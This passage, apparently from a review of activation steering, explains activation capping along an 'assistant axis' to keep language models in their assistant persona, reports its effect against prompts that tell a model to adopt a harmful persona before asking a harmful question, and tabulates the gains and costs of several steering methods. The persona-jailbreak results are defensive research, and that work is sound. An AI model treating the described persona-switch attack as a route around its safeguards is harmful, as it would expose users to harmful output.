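Activation capping avoids a constant push by editing an activation only when it falls below a limit. Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, developed the method to stop a model from drifting out of its default persona, that of a helpful assistant. The axis is a direction v that separates this persona from the other characters a model can adopt. With v scaled to length 1, the edit is

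o + max(τ − o · v, 0) v

where τ is the limit. If v = (1, 0) and τ = 5, the activation (2, 3) becomes (5, 3), while (6, 3) stays the same. Despite its name, the method sets a minimum. Like Herbster and colleagues' target rule, it fully replaces the projection of every activation it edits, but it raises that projection only as far as the limit.

Lu and colleagues calculated projections for 912,000 samples, in which each model either acted as the assistant or played another role. They tried several percentiles of these projections as the limit and found that the 25th gave the best balance between safety and performance. That value is close to the average for ordinary assistant responses. If those responses are spread evenly around their average, about half fall below the limit. The method may therefore make many small changes to normal replies, as well as larger ones to unusual activations.

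The best settings capped 8 of Qwen3 32B's 64 layers and 16 of Llama 3.3 70B's 80 layers, all in the second half of the model. Capping a single layer was not enough. The team tested these settings on 1,100 prompts, each an instruction to adopt a harmful persona followed by a harmful question. Without capping, such prompts produced harmful responses 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. Capping reduced these responses by nearly 60%, so roughly a quarter to a third of the prompts would still produce them.

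Capping did not lower overall performance on four benchmarks, which covered instruction following, knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence, and some settings slightly improved a few scores. Lu and colleagues used these tests to choose which layers to cap and the limit, so the balance might be a little worse on new prompts. None of the benchmarks measures how well a model plays a character, the ability that capping seems most likely to weaken. Requests to write in a particular author's voice were among the messages that moved models away from the assistant persona, so capping could interfere with legitimate creative writing.

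The limit also depends on the language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) compared the average activations for different languages with the English limits in the capped layers of Qwen3 32B and found that the English limits did not transfer. Capping at these limits would alter normal behaviour in a language whose ordinary replies fall below them, and would act only after a larger drift in a language whose replies lie well above them.

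### Comparing gains and costs

The table lists the main results. Only rows from the same study are comparable, because the studies use different scales, tasks and ways of choosing a steering strength. The value before each arrow is for the model without an edit or a behavioural instruction.

| Study | Method and site | Gain on the target | Cost elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprejer and colleagues | Prompting | Behaviour 2.78 → 2.98 out of 5 | MMLU 64.1% → 66.2% |
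| Sprejer and colleagues | Auto Steer, autoencoder features | Behaviour 2.78 → 3.34 out of 5 | MMLU 64.1% → 46.3% |
| Luo and colleagues | Addition, residual stream | Behaviour 1.83 → 2.46 out of 4 | Four benchmarks 59.6% → 20.3% |
| Luo and colleagues | Inference-time intervention, head outputs | Behaviour 1.83 → 2.44 out of 4 | Four benchmarks 59.6% → 26.4% |
| Luo and colleagues | Addition, queries | Behaviour 1.83 → 2.61 out of 4 | Four benchmarks 59.6% → 26.6% |
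| Luo and colleagues | SKOP, queries | Behaviour 1.83 → 2.60 out of 4 | Four benchmarks 59.6% → 55.5% |
| Izawa and colleagues | Addition, residual stream after the MLP | Humour score of 17.8 out of 100 | Coherence kept at 80 or more |
| Izawa and colleagues | Addition, three heads | Humour score of 60.7 out of 100 | Coherence kept at 80 or more |
| Zhu and colleagues | STARS, weak push, MLP output | Lines covered 5.4% → 33.5% | Valid syntax 89.9% → 87.7% |
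| Zhu and colleagues | STARS, strong push, head outputs | Lines covered 5.4% → 34.8% | Valid syntax 89.9% → 79.8% |
| Belitsky and colleagues | Cache steering, stored keys and values | Reasoning accuracy 78.3% → 79.9% | Replies 156 → 297 tokens |
| Lu and colleagues | Capping, residual stream in 8 or 16 layers | Harmful responses down by nearly 60% | No overall loss on four benchmarks |
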